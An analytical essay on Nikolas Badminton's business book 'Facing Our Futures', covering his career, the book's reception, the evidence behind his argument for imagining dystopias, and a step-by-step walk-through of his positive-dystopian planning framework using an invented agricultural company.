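# Nikolas Badminton's "Facing Our Futures" and its method of imagining dystopias

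## The book, its author and its reception

*Facing Our Futures: How Foresight, Futures Design and Strategy Creates Prosperity and Growth* is a business book by Nikolas Badminton, a British-born futurist based in Canada. Bloomsbury Business published it in February 2023. Badminton advises companies and governments on long-term planning. His main claim is that leaders plan better when they imagine how badly things could go as well as how well. His ten-step method for doing this, the positive-dystopian framework, applies two opposed sets of principles, one hopeful and one bleak, to the same facts about the present. The publisher markets the method as the Positive Dystopia Canvas.

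Much of the history of the book and its author comes from Badminton himself, in an interview about his career and a note he wrote in January 2023, a few weeks before publication.

### Badminton's career

Badminton traces his interest in the future to a children's book about the year 2000, full of robots and undersea homes, that his father gave him when he was eight. By about ten he was learning to program. In 1993 he started a degree in applied psychology and computing in the UK. The course covered organisational psychology, cognitive science, complexity theory and the artificial intelligence (AI) of the day, including early neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the links between many simple units). He specialised in AI and built neural networks meant to test whether grammar exists. After graduating he considered research but went into consulting in 1996. He worked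 on technology strategy for some twenty years, with aerospace firms among his clients. He moved to Vancouver in 2008.

Running conferences made Badminton a futurist. On 13 May 2013 he hosted Cyborg Camp in Vancouver with Amber Case, who studies how people and technology evolve together, and Kharis O'Connell. He puts the attendance at 160. A year later, Vancouver Is Awesome's *From Now recap the future lives in Vancouver* (2014) reported on his next event, where about 250 people spent a sunny Saturday hearing about connected cities, health games and, from Badminton, sex and technology. The reporter called him a "digital strategist". Badminton recalls that somebody else first called him a futurist, and that he then tried the title on his LinkedIn profile, where it met some derision before it stuck. He also admits that he made predictions on stage in those years, which he no longer does.

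The dystopian half of Badminton's planning method came out of Dark Futures, a series of evening talks. The publisher's biography of Badminton dates the series to 2013, but he says it grew out of Cyborg Camp, so that date may refer to the earlier event. BetaKit, a technology news site, covered a Dark Futures evening in Vancouver in late November 2015. One speaker explained how a 3D printer can make the single gun part that US law regulates. Another described how an invented online horror figure had led two young girls in Wisconsin to stab a friend, and a third worried about hackers reaching devices inside the human body. The reporter was not persuaded that technology was the threat, since in every story people were using it to hurt each other or themselves. The Meetup programme for the 2016 edition listed talks on "the hidden systems that affect our daily lives", including debt, online learning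 and the comforts of convenience. By the time the book came out, the series had featured more than forty speakers.

In 2021 Badminton bought the website futurist.com from Glen Hiemstra, a futurist he calls a mentor, who also wrote the book's foreword. Badminton now runs a consultancy and think tank from the site. He says he has worked with more than 300 organisations, including Google, NASA and the United Nations.

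### From a chapter to a book

The contract and first draft of *Facing Our Futures* date from 2021, which some references give as the book's date. The idea goes back to around 2018 or 2019, when Badminton wrote an online article about starting from dystopia and presented it at a side event for World Economic Forum people in Singapore. Fellow futurists Theo Priestley and Bronwyn Williams were then looking for contributors to a collection, and he wrote them a chapter of 1,500 to 2,000 words called "Start with Dystopia". In it he proposed that planners begin with how bad things could get, and the editors made it the first chapter. CIR Magazine's *The Future Starts Now by Priestley and Williams* announced the collection for April 2021 in the UK and June in the US.

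The chapter put Badminton in touch with an editor at Bloomsbury, to whom he pitched a whole book. By his account he signed the contract in March 2021, slightly before the chapter was published. He spent the next six months reading and interviewing people in the field, including the futures scholars Wendy Schultz and Joseph Voros and the novelists Madeline Ashby and Karl Schroeder. He also tried out his ideas on his consulting clients, with their knowledge. That autumn he wrote 86,000 words in about 50 days in a borrowed office in Palm Desert, California.

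Badminton later said that he had been trying to reach a word count. Editing cut more than 20,000 words and reduced the draft from twelve chapters to nine. It may also have delayed publication, as GSpeakers' *Nikolas Badminton*, a speaker's biography, still gave the release date as autumn 2022. The US edition appeared on 14 February 2023, the UK edition two days later, and a paperback on 24 October 2024.

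### The working vocabulary

Badminton relies on the term foresight, which in futures work means the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions now. It differs from prediction, which settles on one future and can turn out wrong. The book defines foresight as a shared activity in which people "come together to think critically" about the world and the directions it may take, a definition quoted in TD Magazine's *Back to the Future* (2023).

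An example makes the other terms easier to grasp. For the book, Badminton invented Organization X, an agricultural company that wants to feed very large cities sustainably. He uses it to illustrate the stages of the work in a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service. Suppose, to add some invented detail, that the company's planners read that a dry region has banned watering vegetable fields for a summer.

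That report is a signal, meaning a specific fact, event or story that may indicate a coming change. By itself it proves little, because one dry summer may not be part of a lasting change. But the planners also find that water rights are getting more expensive, that a seed firm is breeding lettuce for salty soil and that several cities are drilling deeper wells. From these signals they infer that fresh water for farming is becoming scarcer, which is a trend, or general direction of change. Badminton adds that trends have momentum because existing conditions produce them.

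A scenario describes how a future might look and whom it would affect, without claiming that it will happen. The planners might describe a city of thirty million people in 2045 where fresh vegetables have become a luxury. Badminton asks for several scenarios covering people of different backgrounds, so besides Organization X and its customers, the planners would have to consider what a street vendor sells that year and what a farmer upstream does without water.

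Futures design uses scenarios, stories, images or objects to make an imagined future concrete, so that people can discuss it. Planners might, for example, print a school canteen's menu for a week in 2045 and pass it round the boardroom. Badminton writes stories with his clients for the same purpose. He advises including the dull parts of life, such as waste collection and accountancy, and making the bad outcomes worse. He thinks people have to feel a future before they will take it seriously.

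Backcasting starts from an imagined future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it or prevent it. If the planners want a 2045 menu with cheap greens on it, they ask what would have to be in place by 2040, then by 2035, until they reach something the company can decide this year, perhaps whether to invest in recycling city wastewater. They can also work backwards from the bleak menu to find the points at which the company could still have changed course.

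### Chapters and intended readers

Badminton's *Facing Our Futures* (2023) has 256 pages. It opens with Hiemstra's foreword and a preface, "From Futurist to Hope Engineer". "Hope Engineer" is a title Badminton gives himself. Chapter 1, "What is Foresight?", describes the discipline, and chapter 2, "Looking Back Towards Our Futures", covers the past. Chapter 3, "Don't Be Afraid of the Dark", covers why people avoid thinking about bad outcomes. Chapter 4 is titled "Lessons from the Frontlines".

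Chapter 5 shares the book's title, and chapter 6, "Global Water-Energy-Food Futures", has the same subject as the Organization X example. Chapters 7 and 8 are "Igniting Imagination" and "Backcasting", and the book closes with chapter 9, "Futures Consciousness". Badminton takes that phrase from Thomas Lombardo, who uses it for a set of personal qualities that includes self-awareness, a long sense of time, courage and humility. Badminton wants everyone in an organisation to develop these qualities. He also wants each organisation to appoint a board-level chief futurist, because he thinks people with other jobs will never make time to think about the future.

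The publisher addresses the book to chief executives, executive teams, government leaders and policymakers. Badminton was more modest in his note of January 2023, calling it simpler than many texts on futures design and "an entry level and reference more than anything else". He reported that some people who received early copies struggled to connect with it. He has also said that readers can skip the two or three chapters on his method and still get a decent grounding in the history of futures thinking and how to set up a futures programme.

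### Reception

Much of the praise for Badminton's book is publicity. It is sold with nine endorsements, which publishers gather to sell books and print only when favourable. The entrepreneur Josh Linkner calls it a "must-read masterpiece", and Paul Polman, a former chief executive of Unilever, commends its "proven methods". Another endorser, Bronwyn Williams, co-edited the collection in which "Start with Dystopia" appeared. The most interesting endorsement comes from Loes Damhof, who holds a UNESCO chair in futures literacy and so knows the field from the academic side. She recommends the book to both new and experienced futurists.

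Claims about the book's Amazon ranking have grown over time. In November 2022, three months before publication, it was Amazon's top "hot new release" in a single category, Business Research and Development, a ranking that can only have reflected advance orders. Badminton's promotional material later called it a "No. 1" best seller in that category, and NRF Protect's *Nikolas Badminton*, a conference biography, calls it his "number one best selling book" without mentioning the category. None of these claims includes a sales figure.

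The J.P. Morgan selection counts for more because people outside the publishing house chose the book over others. J.P. Morgan's *Summer Reading List 2023* (2023) has twelve titles, including a cowboy's lessons in leadership and an illustrated guide to trees. According to Funds Society, an investment news outlet, the bank's client advisors around the world suggested hundreds of non-fiction books, and the bank narrowed these down by timeliness, quality and appeal to its clients. A sub-committee of more junior advisors from four regions separately picked *Facing Our Futures* as the first "Next Gen Pick", a title for clients and colleagues early in their careers. They wanted a book that would engage the bank's clientele and had no reason to test whether its planning method works.

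The Next Big Idea Club featured the book in March 2023. Its page contains only Badminton's own summary, with no assessment of the book. According to the conference biography, the club also placed it among its top fifty business books of 2023. On publication day, a podcaster released a 90-minute conversation with Badminton, Socrates's *Nikolas Badminton on Facing Our Futures* (2023), and told listeners that Badminton was a friend. The same host had given the closing speech at a Dark Futures event in Toronto (Danaylov, *Nikola Danaylov at Dark Futures*, 2019).

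Reviewers with no evident tie to Badminton disagree about the book. The warmest review is *Facing Our Futures* in the human resources magazine theHRDirector, where the consultant Jim Kennedy writes that few business books have had such a lasting effect on him, and that this one fired his imagination for the best and the worst of futures. He finds the tools unsophisticated and thinks the process is clever because it is simple. His one real doubt is whether a reader could learn to run such a workshop from the book, since it takes a skilled facilitator and Badminton has had years of practice. Publishers Weekly's *Facing Our Futures* (2022) judged the method too complicated to be useful, while the reviewer for TD Magazine stayed sceptical about the value of foresight itself.

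Two years after the book's publication, Marcella Bremer, a consultant on workplace culture, called it practical, realistic and "highly recommended" in *Foresight* (2025). She values the framework because it makes planners look for the best and the worst outcome at every stage, whereas people at work normally expect more of the same. She also likes its scenarios for the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s, which make companies look further ahead than usual. Her approval carries some weight because she works with organisations and evidently knows the method in detail. But she is an ally of Badminton, writing that the two are "on the same page", and she offers her own foresight services at the end of the article. She does not say whether she has used the framework with a client, or with what results.

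Badminton's book had only 32 ratings at one count on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Seven readers gave it five stars, eleven gave four, nine gave three, five gave two and none gave one. The average of about 3.6 is respectable, but a handful of new ratings could shift it noticeably. Of the four readers who also commented, one called the framework the best tool for strategy planning. Another liked the substance less than expected because the book seemed dry, a complaint Badminton had already heard from reviewers. He answered in his interview that dryness is a matter of how readers choose to see the work that has to be done.

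No academic journal appears to have reviewed *Facing Our Futures*. Damhof's one- or two-sentence endorsement is the closest thing to a scholarly opinion of it.

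## The argument for imagining bad futures

The argument that Badminton carried from "Start with Dystopia" into the book has four premises:

1. Organisations plan over short cycles and by "yesterday's logic", assuming that what worked before will go on working.
2. Bias and incentives keep leaders from looking at bad outcomes.
3. Imagining bad outcomes exposes weaknesses that ordinary planning misses.
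4. Leaders who know about those weaknesses make better plans.

If all four hold, planners should begin with how bad things could get.

### Short cycles and reluctant leaders

Badminton calls short-term thinking "endemic and dangerous" and wants companies to look 10, 20, 30 or even more than 100 years ahead. He blames election cycles and pay schemes that reward chief executives for short-term growth. Some data support him. Fortune (2017) reported on a McKinsey index of 615 large and mid-sized US companies, based on signs such as investment, share buybacks and accounting tactics that lift quarterly earnings. Over a decade, the companies with a long-term outlook did better on revenue, earnings, profit and market value. But a company that is already doing well can more easily afford to invest and has less reason to make its results look better than they are, so success may encourage a long-term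 outlook as well as result from it.

Short cycles may also be sensible, because nobody knows much about 2075 and a company that runs out of money this year won't survive until then. One of Badminton's agricultural clients did one piece of futures work with him, then had to go back to dealing with food at risk of spoiling and shipping containers that cost five times as much as the year before. The chief futurist he recommends would have time to think about the distant future but would still find it just as hard to predict.

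Badminton (2022) wrote on his website that every client starts by asking for "something positive and motivational". He attributes leaders' reluctance to imagine dystopias to confirmation bias and negativity bias. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, fits his account, but psychologists normally use "negativity bias" to mean giving bad news more weight than good, which ought to draw leaders towards dystopias. Optimism bias, the tendency to expect things to go better than they are likely to, would explain the reluctance better.

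Many people already imagine bad futures without being prompted. Bremer cites a 2017 survey in which only 13% of the public thought the world was getting better, and a 2020 poll in which 56% of British and 65% of French respondents expected Western civilisation as they know it to collapse within twenty years. Her explanation, which fits Badminton's argument, is that people dread the future privately but that anything other than progress is taboo at work.

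Professional futurists may already consider bad futures, though. *Seeding Transformation* (Blanke and Cascelli, 2026), a master's thesis based partly on interviews with Badminton and other practitioners, criticises mainstream foresight for putting risk management first and overlooking emotion. If that criticism is right, Badminton's premise is more accurate for organisations that do no foresight work than for those that do some.

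### From imagining to acting

Some evidence suggests that scenarios help people notice things. In a round-up of research, the World Economic Forum (2023) described organisations that planned together for the uncertainty of Brexit. They identified parts of their environment that they would have missed by planning separately. They also came to think they could jointly influence things each had considered beyond its control. However, the benefit came from planning together, and the scenarios did not have to be bleak.

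Very bleak scenarios may hide weaknesses. In *The End Of The World Isn't As Likely As Humans Fighting Back*, the professional futurist Cascio (2013) calls world-ending scenarios "trite at best, counter-productive at worst" as a tool of foresight. He objects that they present everybody as equally doomed. Real disasters hit some places much harder than others, and even within one region some communities have far more resources to cope. A scenario in which everyone is doomed leaves out these details, which would be useful to planners. Badminton can accept most of this, since he asks for several scenarios covering people of different backgrounds. Cascio's objection applies to careless dystopias and to workshops that stop after imagining a terrible future.

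The argument is weaker on whether people who see a weakness will act on it. Executives can spend a morning imagining their company's ruin and still leave its budget unchanged. Badminton tries to prevent this by involving the most senior people, often including the chief executive. But his sessions with them typically consist of a talk and three to three and a half hours of work, and he concedes that clients who want concrete steps afterwards have to spend more time.

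### Two meanings of "dystopia"

Badminton has used "dystopia" in two senses. In "Start with Dystopia", true dystopias are fantastical disasters, such as Iceland being torn apart. He uses the same sense in the abstract of an online talk for FITC, an events organiser, where he describes a dystopia as "a twisted world that doesn't exist" and the worst situation anyone can imagine. He argues there that such disasters are useful because they "nullify yesterday's logic". Extending past trends would not lead anyone to imagine Iceland torn apart, for example.

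By 2023 dystopian futures had become "highly likely". In passages that Bremer quotes from the book, they result from short-term thinking, ill-informed decisions and unforeseen risks. In these futures, billionaires and shareholders come before the people who use their products, nobody checks leaders' egos, and companies and governments keep everyone under surveillance. Badminton writes in his own summary that the principles behind such a world resemble how much of big business already works. This kind of dystopia can come about without a catastrophe if present practices continue.

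A scenario has to be severe to expose a weakness, but it does not have to be likely. A planner at Organization X who imagines Iceland torn apart might notice that the company flies all its seed across the North Atlantic. The company relies on those flights even if the disaster is absurd, and in April 2010 the eruption of one Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace for days.

Likelihood matters once the company has to decide what to spend money on, because it cannot guard against everything its staff can imagine. It also matters to the complaint about leaders, who are not at fault for ignoring a fantasy. The argument as a whole therefore depends on the 2023 sense, and the fantastical disasters help with only one step of it. This is a difficulty for Badminton, because calling a future "highly likely" is a forecast, and he says he no longer makes forecasts.

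### The futures cone

Badminton sorts futures with the futures cone, a diagram that starts at a point representing the present and widens as it extends into the future. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces it to Charles Taylor of the US Army War College, who in 1990 drew a "cone of plausibility" that also extended into the past. Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold published a version in 1994 with four classes of future: possible, plausible, probable and preferable. Voros began adapting the cone in 2000 and added more classes.

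Most of his classes sit inside one another. From the narrowest to the widest, with invented examples for Organization X, they are:

- **Projected:** the present simply continues. Irrigation water gets dearer at today's rate.
- **Probable:** likely, usually on the basis of current trends. Several dry regions ration water for farms.
- **Plausible:** could happen, given how people now understand the world. A major river runs dry three summers in a row.
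- **Possible:** might happen, but only with knowledge that nobody has yet. Somebody breeds a lettuce that grows in seawater.
- **Preposterous:** seems ridiculous or impossible. Rain stops falling on an entire continent.

Preferable futures can lie in any of these classes, since they depend on what people want. Futures nobody has imagined lie outside the cone, and Voros compares them to the darkness outside a headlight's beam. He stresses that the classes reflect people's judgements at a given moment. The first Moon landing, for example, moved through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it happened.

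Voros added the preposterous class because "possible" did not capture how vehemently some people refuse even to consider certain ideas, and as homage to the futurist James Dator, who holds that "any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous". Badminton favours this class because a future that everyone already accepts will not disturb planners' assumptions. He wants them to consider "the possible and the preposterous" without discounting any idea. Dator's rule does not imply that ridiculous ideas are useful, and most are not. Badminton's own dystopias have moved between classes. Iceland torn apart is a preposterous future, but his 2023 world of greed and surveillance is at least probable and, by his account, close to projected.

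John Verdon, a reader of Voros's article, criticised the cone on the grounds that people can calculate a probability only when they know every possible outcome, as they do with a die. He argued that consultants who label a future "probable" therefore give managers false confidence. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* reviewed fourteen versions of the cone and found little consistency among them and little scientific discussion of the diagram.

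*Sustainable Technological Futures*, a paper on design, makes a deeper criticism. It argues that the single point at the tip assumes one present shared by everybody and a Western idea of history and time. "Preferable" then tends to mean what suits wealthy countries and corporations. The paper's example is Futurama, the giant model of a motorway-covered America that General Motors showed at the 1939 New York World's Fair. Badminton is also suspicious of corporate visions, but the criticism applies to him too if only a company's executives take part.

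### Black swans and black elephants

Badminton also claims that the cone helps planners predict black swans. The term comes from the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who defines it in the prologue to *The Black Swan*. A black swan is an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to. Its impact is extreme, and afterwards people explain it as though they could have seen it coming.

The claim fails by that definition, because an event that the cone leads a planner to predict is not a black swan for that planner. In Euromoney's *Nassim Taleb's five ways to beat black swans*, Taleb himself rules out predicting the next black swan and advises people to make themselves robust instead. He and two co-authors also named trying to manage risk by predicting extreme events as the first of six common mistakes, according to *The Six Mistakes Executives Make in Risk Management*, the NC State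 ERM Initiative's summary of their article.

A weaker version of the claim is defensible. Taleb says that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Christmas is one for the turkey but not for the butcher. Planners who look at their business from enough other people's positions should therefore be surprised less often. They can also use an invented disaster to find out how much damage the company could take without forecasting anything, which is close to Taleb's own advice.

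A black elephant is a cross between a black swan and the elephant in the room, meaning a disaster that many people see coming but nobody deals with. Badminton's example is the pandemic. Public health experts had warned of one for years, and the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016. The example weakens his argument, because people had imagined this disaster in some detail and many countries still ran short of masks and tests when COVID-19 arrived. More imagination would not have helped much unless countries were also willing to spend money on preparing.

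### Whether foresight pays

The reviewer for TD Magazine, who was new to the subject, thought that Badminton "doesn't do enough to confirm the value of foresight". The reviewer wrote that people who try to predict the future have failed repeatedly, and doubted that anyone can gain insight beyond the next five or perhaps ten years. Badminton usually answers such doubts by saying that he explores futures and does not predict them. That is a fair answer to the complaint about accuracy, but it doesn't show that foresight is valuable. If foresight shouldn't be judged by whether its futures come true, its defenders have to show that it improves decisions or results.

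Badminton's evidence for this is Rohrbeck and Kum's 2018 study, *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*. The researchers invited 467 European multinationals with revenues above €100 million to answer a questionnaire in autumn 2008. Of these, 135 took part and 83 gave usable answers. Seven years later, the researchers could find profit figures for 70 of them and market values for 42.

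Rohrbeck and Kum used thirty-five questions to assess how well each firm noticed change, worked out what the change meant and tried out responses. The weakest of these three areas set the firm's level of maturity, from one to four. Ten more questions covered how complex and volatile its surroundings were, and the higher of those two scores set its level of need. They compared the two levels and sorted the firms into four groups. The profit figures below are for 2015, before interest, tax and depreciation.

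| Group in 2008 | Foresight compared with need | Average profitability | Growth in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Matches it | 16% | 75% |
| Neurotic | Exceeds it | about 10% | −6% |
| Vulnerable | One level short | about 10% | about 38% |
| In danger | Two or more levels short | about 9% | −1% |
| All firms | | 12% | 25% |

Badminton's two favourite figures come from the top and bottom rows, where 16 is 33% more than 12 and 75 is 200% more than 25. His summary of the book describes vigilant companies as 33% more profitable, with a 200% higher "growth rate". This is nearly the same wording as a university press release by Schrøder (2018), which leaves out what was growing. In a podcast interview he recalled the figures as 33% more revenue and 200% higher market capitalisation, but both are wrong. The study compared profitability, not revenue, and a vigilant firm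 worth €100 million in 2008 would on average have reached €175 million, 40% more than the €125 million for the average firm.

Even so, vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable fifth in their industries and only 24% of the least profitable fifth. Rohrbeck and Kum also checked whether good companies are simply good at everything, including foresight. In 2008, the top performers were less well prepared than the bottom ones, which makes the simplest version of that explanation less likely.

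Rohrbeck and Kum's study does not establish that foresight caused the profits. Only about twenty vigilant firms had profit data, and the researchers treated any difference above 15% as significant instead of running a statistical test. Firms that were struggling in 2008, during the financial crisis, also had more room to improve. That could explain some of the prepared firms' improvement, but not why they ended up above average. The paper also describes individual cases, including car makers that scouted Silicon Valley and a bank that missed the move to digital payments. But Rohrbeck and Kum chose only firms that fitted the pattern they expected, and they accept that such cases cannot establish causes. They recommend larger samples that take account of research spending, past performance and ownership. An earlier paper, *Managers' foresight matters*, also found only a correlation, of moderate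 strength, between foresight and performance in Swedish programming firms.

A more basic problem for Badminton's argument is that the questionnaire has no question about whether anyone imagines worst cases. It covers whether firms scan the political environment, share information and connect foresight to research. The closest item is whether people frequently challenge basic assumptions, which a company could do using only optimistic scenarios. Even if foresight caused all of the extra profit, the study could not show that imagining dystopias contributed to it.

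The "neurotic" firms, which did more foresight than their surroundings called for, are also a problem for Badminton. None was among the most profitable in its industry, and their market value shrank. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that such firms may lack persistence or carry out new plans badly. The group is small, but its results do not support telling every organisation to appoint a chief futurist and look a century ahead.

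### Warnings that narrow the imagination

Long before Badminton's book, the futures scholar Richard Slaughter argued that the field already had too many dystopias. *Futures beyond dystopia* (Slaughter, 1998) describes a "binary future" in which nearly every story or scenario is either a naive tale of technological progress or a vision of collapse, which he names after the film *Terminator 2*. He grants that bleak stories work as warnings, but argues that when people see little else, these stories become a default that limits what they can imagine. He praises William Gibson's novel *Idoru* and Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* for making readers feel what life in a technology-saturated world would be like, but notes that neither suggests a way to any other kind of world.

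Slaughter and Badminton largely agree about what is wrong, and both blame greed, ego and short-term thinking. But Slaughter wants futurists to question the assumptions that optimists and pessimists share, and one of his suggestions is to imagine a society that has replaced endless material growth with an ethic of "enoughness". Badminton is not well placed to ask that of his readers, because his book's subtitle promises "prosperity and growth". He could reply that he insists on many futures and always pairs the bleak with the hopeful. This pairing is what worries Slaughter, though, because a choice between two extremes can be mistaken for a full range. Slaughter's diagnosis does not depend on his own solution, which draws on spiritual traditions and the philosopher Ken Wilber and which few boards would adopt.

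Experiments could test whether bleak scenarios spur people to plan or leave them paralysed. Researchers could give similar teams the same facts, randomly assign each team to a dystopian or a neutral exercise, and compare the plans they produced and, some months later, what they had carried out. None of the studies above did this. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, explains that part of the difficulty is that an experiment isolates one cause by holding everything else fixed, whereas futures work stresses how open and uncertain the world is. Derbyshire still thinks experiments are worthwhile, provided researchers distinguish between repeating a study exactly and testing the same idea in a different way.

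The evidence for starting from hope is no better. Blanke and Cascelli ran two series of workshops in which fourteen people explored the futures they wanted through art, meditation and conversation, and reported that participants' hope and sense of agency changed. The study had no comparison group that started with dystopia.

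## The positive-dystopian framework, step by step

Planners who use Badminton's framework start from both hope and dystopia, using the same facts for each. He built the hopeful half first, around 2020, for a client who wanted to get up to speed in four or five hours. He added the dystopian half in late 2021, while he was writing the book.

No complete list of the ten steps seems to be freely available outside the book, but other accounts describe most of the process. In Bremer's account, which is the fullest, planners set a focal issue, set foundational principles, scan themes, find signals, identify trends and develop scenarios, which then inform the organisation's strategy. According to Publishers Weekly, planners form hypotheses in the first step and write "what if" statements in the seventh. Badminton says they also think up possible solutions between finding the trends and writing those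 statements.

### Opposed principles

In this method, a principle is a rule for judging solutions, and planners write their principles down before they start scanning. Each positive principle has a dystopian counterpart. In Bremer's example, the positive principle is to consider solutions from the perspective of human needs, and the dystopian one is to start from what technology can do, "with human needs as secondary and inconvenient". Badminton gave another example in a 2023 interview, contrasting equality and equity with profit at any cost.

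The planners then take the same signals and trends through both sets of principles. Badminton expects the positive path to give them an ideal state to work towards and some ideas for getting there. In the passage Bremer quotes, this ideal includes an end to war and everyone owning their own data, so no company could reach it alone. Badminton expects the dystopian path to reveal risks, especially from bad decisions or having the wrong people in charge, and to show where society needs rules.

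Using the same evidence for both futures is a good idea because it stops optimists and pessimists from citing different facts, as they often do. The two futures should differ only because people in them made different choices, some of which a company can control. But Badminton's pairs are not strict opposites. The opposite of putting people first is putting them second, and calling them "inconvenient" adds contempt. Profit is not the opposite of equality either, since a company can pursue both. Planners who change several things at once cannot tell which change made the future bad.

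### Organization X on both paths

Organization X struggles to feed very large cities because water, energy and food depend on one another. Crops need water, pumping and cleaning water takes energy, and many power stations need water for cooling. Badminton supplied the company and the problem, but the details below are invented for illustration.

The planners begin with the focal issue of how to supply affordable fresh vegetables to a city of thirty million people in 2045. They adopt the two principles about human needs and technology. They then pick water rights, electricity and city diets as themes to scan.

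Badminton recommends scanning for signals for 15 to 30 minutes each morning with news searches, and also using email alerts, podcasts and online forums. This takes little time, but alerts find only the words that somebody thought to enter, so they are poorly suited to finding preposterous ideas. His own client work seems more demanding. In *Hope Engineering with Nik Badminton*, a Think Forward podcast recorded in February 2025, he recommends taking three to five signals and asking what they would change in operations, ethics, policy and the market. For a project on chocolate, one starting point was that Ghana will probably become unable to grow cacao sometime between 2050 and 2080. He then considered whether factories could produce cocoa from cells and what would happen if a shortage forced the big manufacturers to work together. He left out 3D-printed chocolate because others had already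 worked through that signal.

Organization X's planners have already inferred from their signals that fresh water for farming is becoming scarcer. Suppose they identify a second trend, that solar power is getting cheaper. Together, the two trends suggest indoor farms beside the city's wastewater works as a solution. The farms use solar power to clean the wastewater and then grow vegetables in it. The company builds these farms on both paths.

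Next, the planners write "what if" statements. In Badminton's template, each statement includes a future date, the solutions in place by then, the opportunities and risks they create, and the kinds of change that follow, such as financial, political or cultural. On the positive path, the planners might ask, "What if, by 2045, the farms reserve half their crop for schools and street vendors, which brings dependable customers and thin margins and ties the company to city politics?" On the dystopian path, they might ask, "What if, by 2045, the company has bought the water rights of every farmer upstream and sells its vegetables to whoever pays most, which makes it rich and widely hated?"

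They expand each statement into scenarios for three decades.

| | Positive path | Dystopian path |
|---|---|---|
| 2030s | The city and the company open the first farm. School canteens get a fixed share of the crop. | During a drought, the company buys water rights upstream at low prices. Small farms close. |
| 2040s | Ten farms run on one power grid. A heatwave brings the grid down and the city loses a month's vegetables. | A bag of spinach costs half a day's wages. The company hires guards for its pipelines. |
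| 2050s | Each farm has its own power supply, and farmers upstream own shares in the business. | A new city government seizes the farms without compensation. |

On the dystopian path, buying up water rights could eventually lead to the company losing its farms, so the board might decide now to lease water instead. The positive path also includes a risk, the reliance on a single grid, so the planners should look for risks on both paths. A political risk specialist might have warned the board about seizure without this exercise, but directors who have traced the steps from their own decision to the loss of the farms may take the warning more seriously.

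### What stories add

So far, Organization X's city has no individual characters. Badminton argues in Flux Trends' *Scenarios as stories that change the world with Nikolas Badminton (Ep. 6)* (2025) that people hardly recognise themselves when they imagine their lives 20 or 30 years ahead, so they feel like strangers in a scenario. A story gives them a character to care about. He thinks this also deepens their empathy for people today and helps them understand what it would take to reach that future.

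Badminton likes stories of about 250 words, and at the time he was pairing some with images and invented objects for a client. He also suggests branching stories, in which readers make decisions and see where each leads, though he warns these take a long time to write.

For the bleak half, Badminton advises writers to consider the opposite of each outcome and then make it worse, with "more death, more despair" and more harm to the people least able to react. He wants more villains, and heroes who are queer, disabled or on low incomes instead of rugged billionaires like Batman. Organization X's planners might write about a street vendor. In the positive version, her stall does well selling vegetables the farms reserve for her. In the opposite version, she can't afford any stock. The planners could make this worse by having her buy spinach that her son steals from the farms, and then having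 a guard shoot him one night. A director will probably remember that story longer than a line about security costs in a table.

A vivid story can also mislead the board, because people tend to judge an event as more likely when they can picture it easily. The board could spend heavily on the most upsetting risk and neglect a duller one. Badminton says that writing about chaos and mayhem is "completely safe and risk-free" because it is fiction, but the decisions that follow do carry risk. Planners would do well to go back to the scenarios before they set a budget.

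Badminton's main example of using stories to engage the public is Vancouver International Airport. In 2017 he wrote five science fiction stories to interest people in the airport's plan for 2037. He told Flux Trends that the airport had planned about six public consultation sessions but held 16 or 17, in three cities, because demand was so high. In 2023 he had said that four were planned and over a dozen held. Both versions describe a large increase, but the stories may not explain all of it, since the airport also ran a video and a media campaign, and people who live near an airport have their own reasons to attend.

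He adds that the airport later built part of one story. He had imagined a vertical farm in a rotunda, and the international terminal now has a glassed-in island forest with sound and screens showing orcas. Badminton puts the match at about 80%, which seems generous, since the airport built a forest rather than a farm. By the end of the conversation, one of the hosts recalled the figure as "90 something percent". The project supports his view that stories can draw a crowd, but it does not test the framework, which he developed several years later.

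For the book, Badminton wrote a story about a girl who becomes involved in an illegal data deal that uses her body as the storage device. His publisher did not like having fiction in the middle of a non-fiction book, and the story became what he calls the "lost chapter".

### Back to present strategy

To connect these futures to present decisions, Badminton backcasts from twenty years ahead to ten, then five, then three. If Organization X wants its farms to be feeding the city in 2046, it might need a long-term supply contract by 2036, a working pilot farm by 2031 and a site by 2029. At each stage the planners look for gaps, such as a technology that doesn't exist yet or is still in early development.

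Badminton worked with a large technology company to apply the same thinking to its existing projects. He describes going through a list of, say, 100 initiatives and asking whether each would have a place in the futures the company had explored. If one would be out of date, the company asks what should replace it and what it can put in place now. Using both paths could make this check more informative. A project that makes money on both is fairly safe, while one that makes money only on the dystopian path deserves hard questions from the board.

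Badminton recommends appointing a chief futurist to keep this work going. The role would be separate from the chief strategy officer's, but the futurist would work with the strategy team and bring in outside experts. Boards may not keep such a post for long. Badminton told Think Forward that Silicon Valley companies had "cancelled their big futures projects" in pursuit of profit, and that some organisations shelved the results of futures work.

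For everyone else, Badminton offers Lombardo's futures consciousness, which he calls "a deeply spiritual practice in many ways". Its qualities include gratitude, love, tenacity and "cosmic consciousness". A company can encourage people to be curious and to think further ahead, but it would struggle to assess their cosmic consciousness.

### Who decides what is positive

When Heather Vescent, a futurist and friend of Badminton, asked him who decides what counts as positive or dystopian, he said that he does. He added that what matters is having opposite states to run through the same steps.

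Badminton himself raised a harder case, in which a company could "completely usurp the framework" by declaring the dystopian principles to be its positive ones, because equality threatens its business model. He said the company is welcome to do so and that the output would be just as interesting. He expects, or at least hopes, that anyone who works through both paths will conclude that greed is probably wrong, unless they are "completely sociopathic or psychopathic".

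He gives no evidence for that hope. The steps work the same way whichever set of principles a company prefers, so a greedy board could use its preferred path to plan how to make more money and the other path to anticipate threats such as regulation. If Organization X had such a board, the scenario in which the city seizes its farms might lead it to buy the water rights more quietly and hire better lobbyists.

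Few boards are that cynical, and honest disagreement is probably more common. One director might argue that selling to wealthy customers first would pay for the research that later makes vegetables cheap for everyone, much as early buyers of mobile phones funded cheaper ones. Badminton's principles would put that strategy on the dystopian path, where it will almost certainly end badly because the planners are looking for a bad ending. TD Magazine's reviewer found the book "too ideological", and that criticism is partly justified here.

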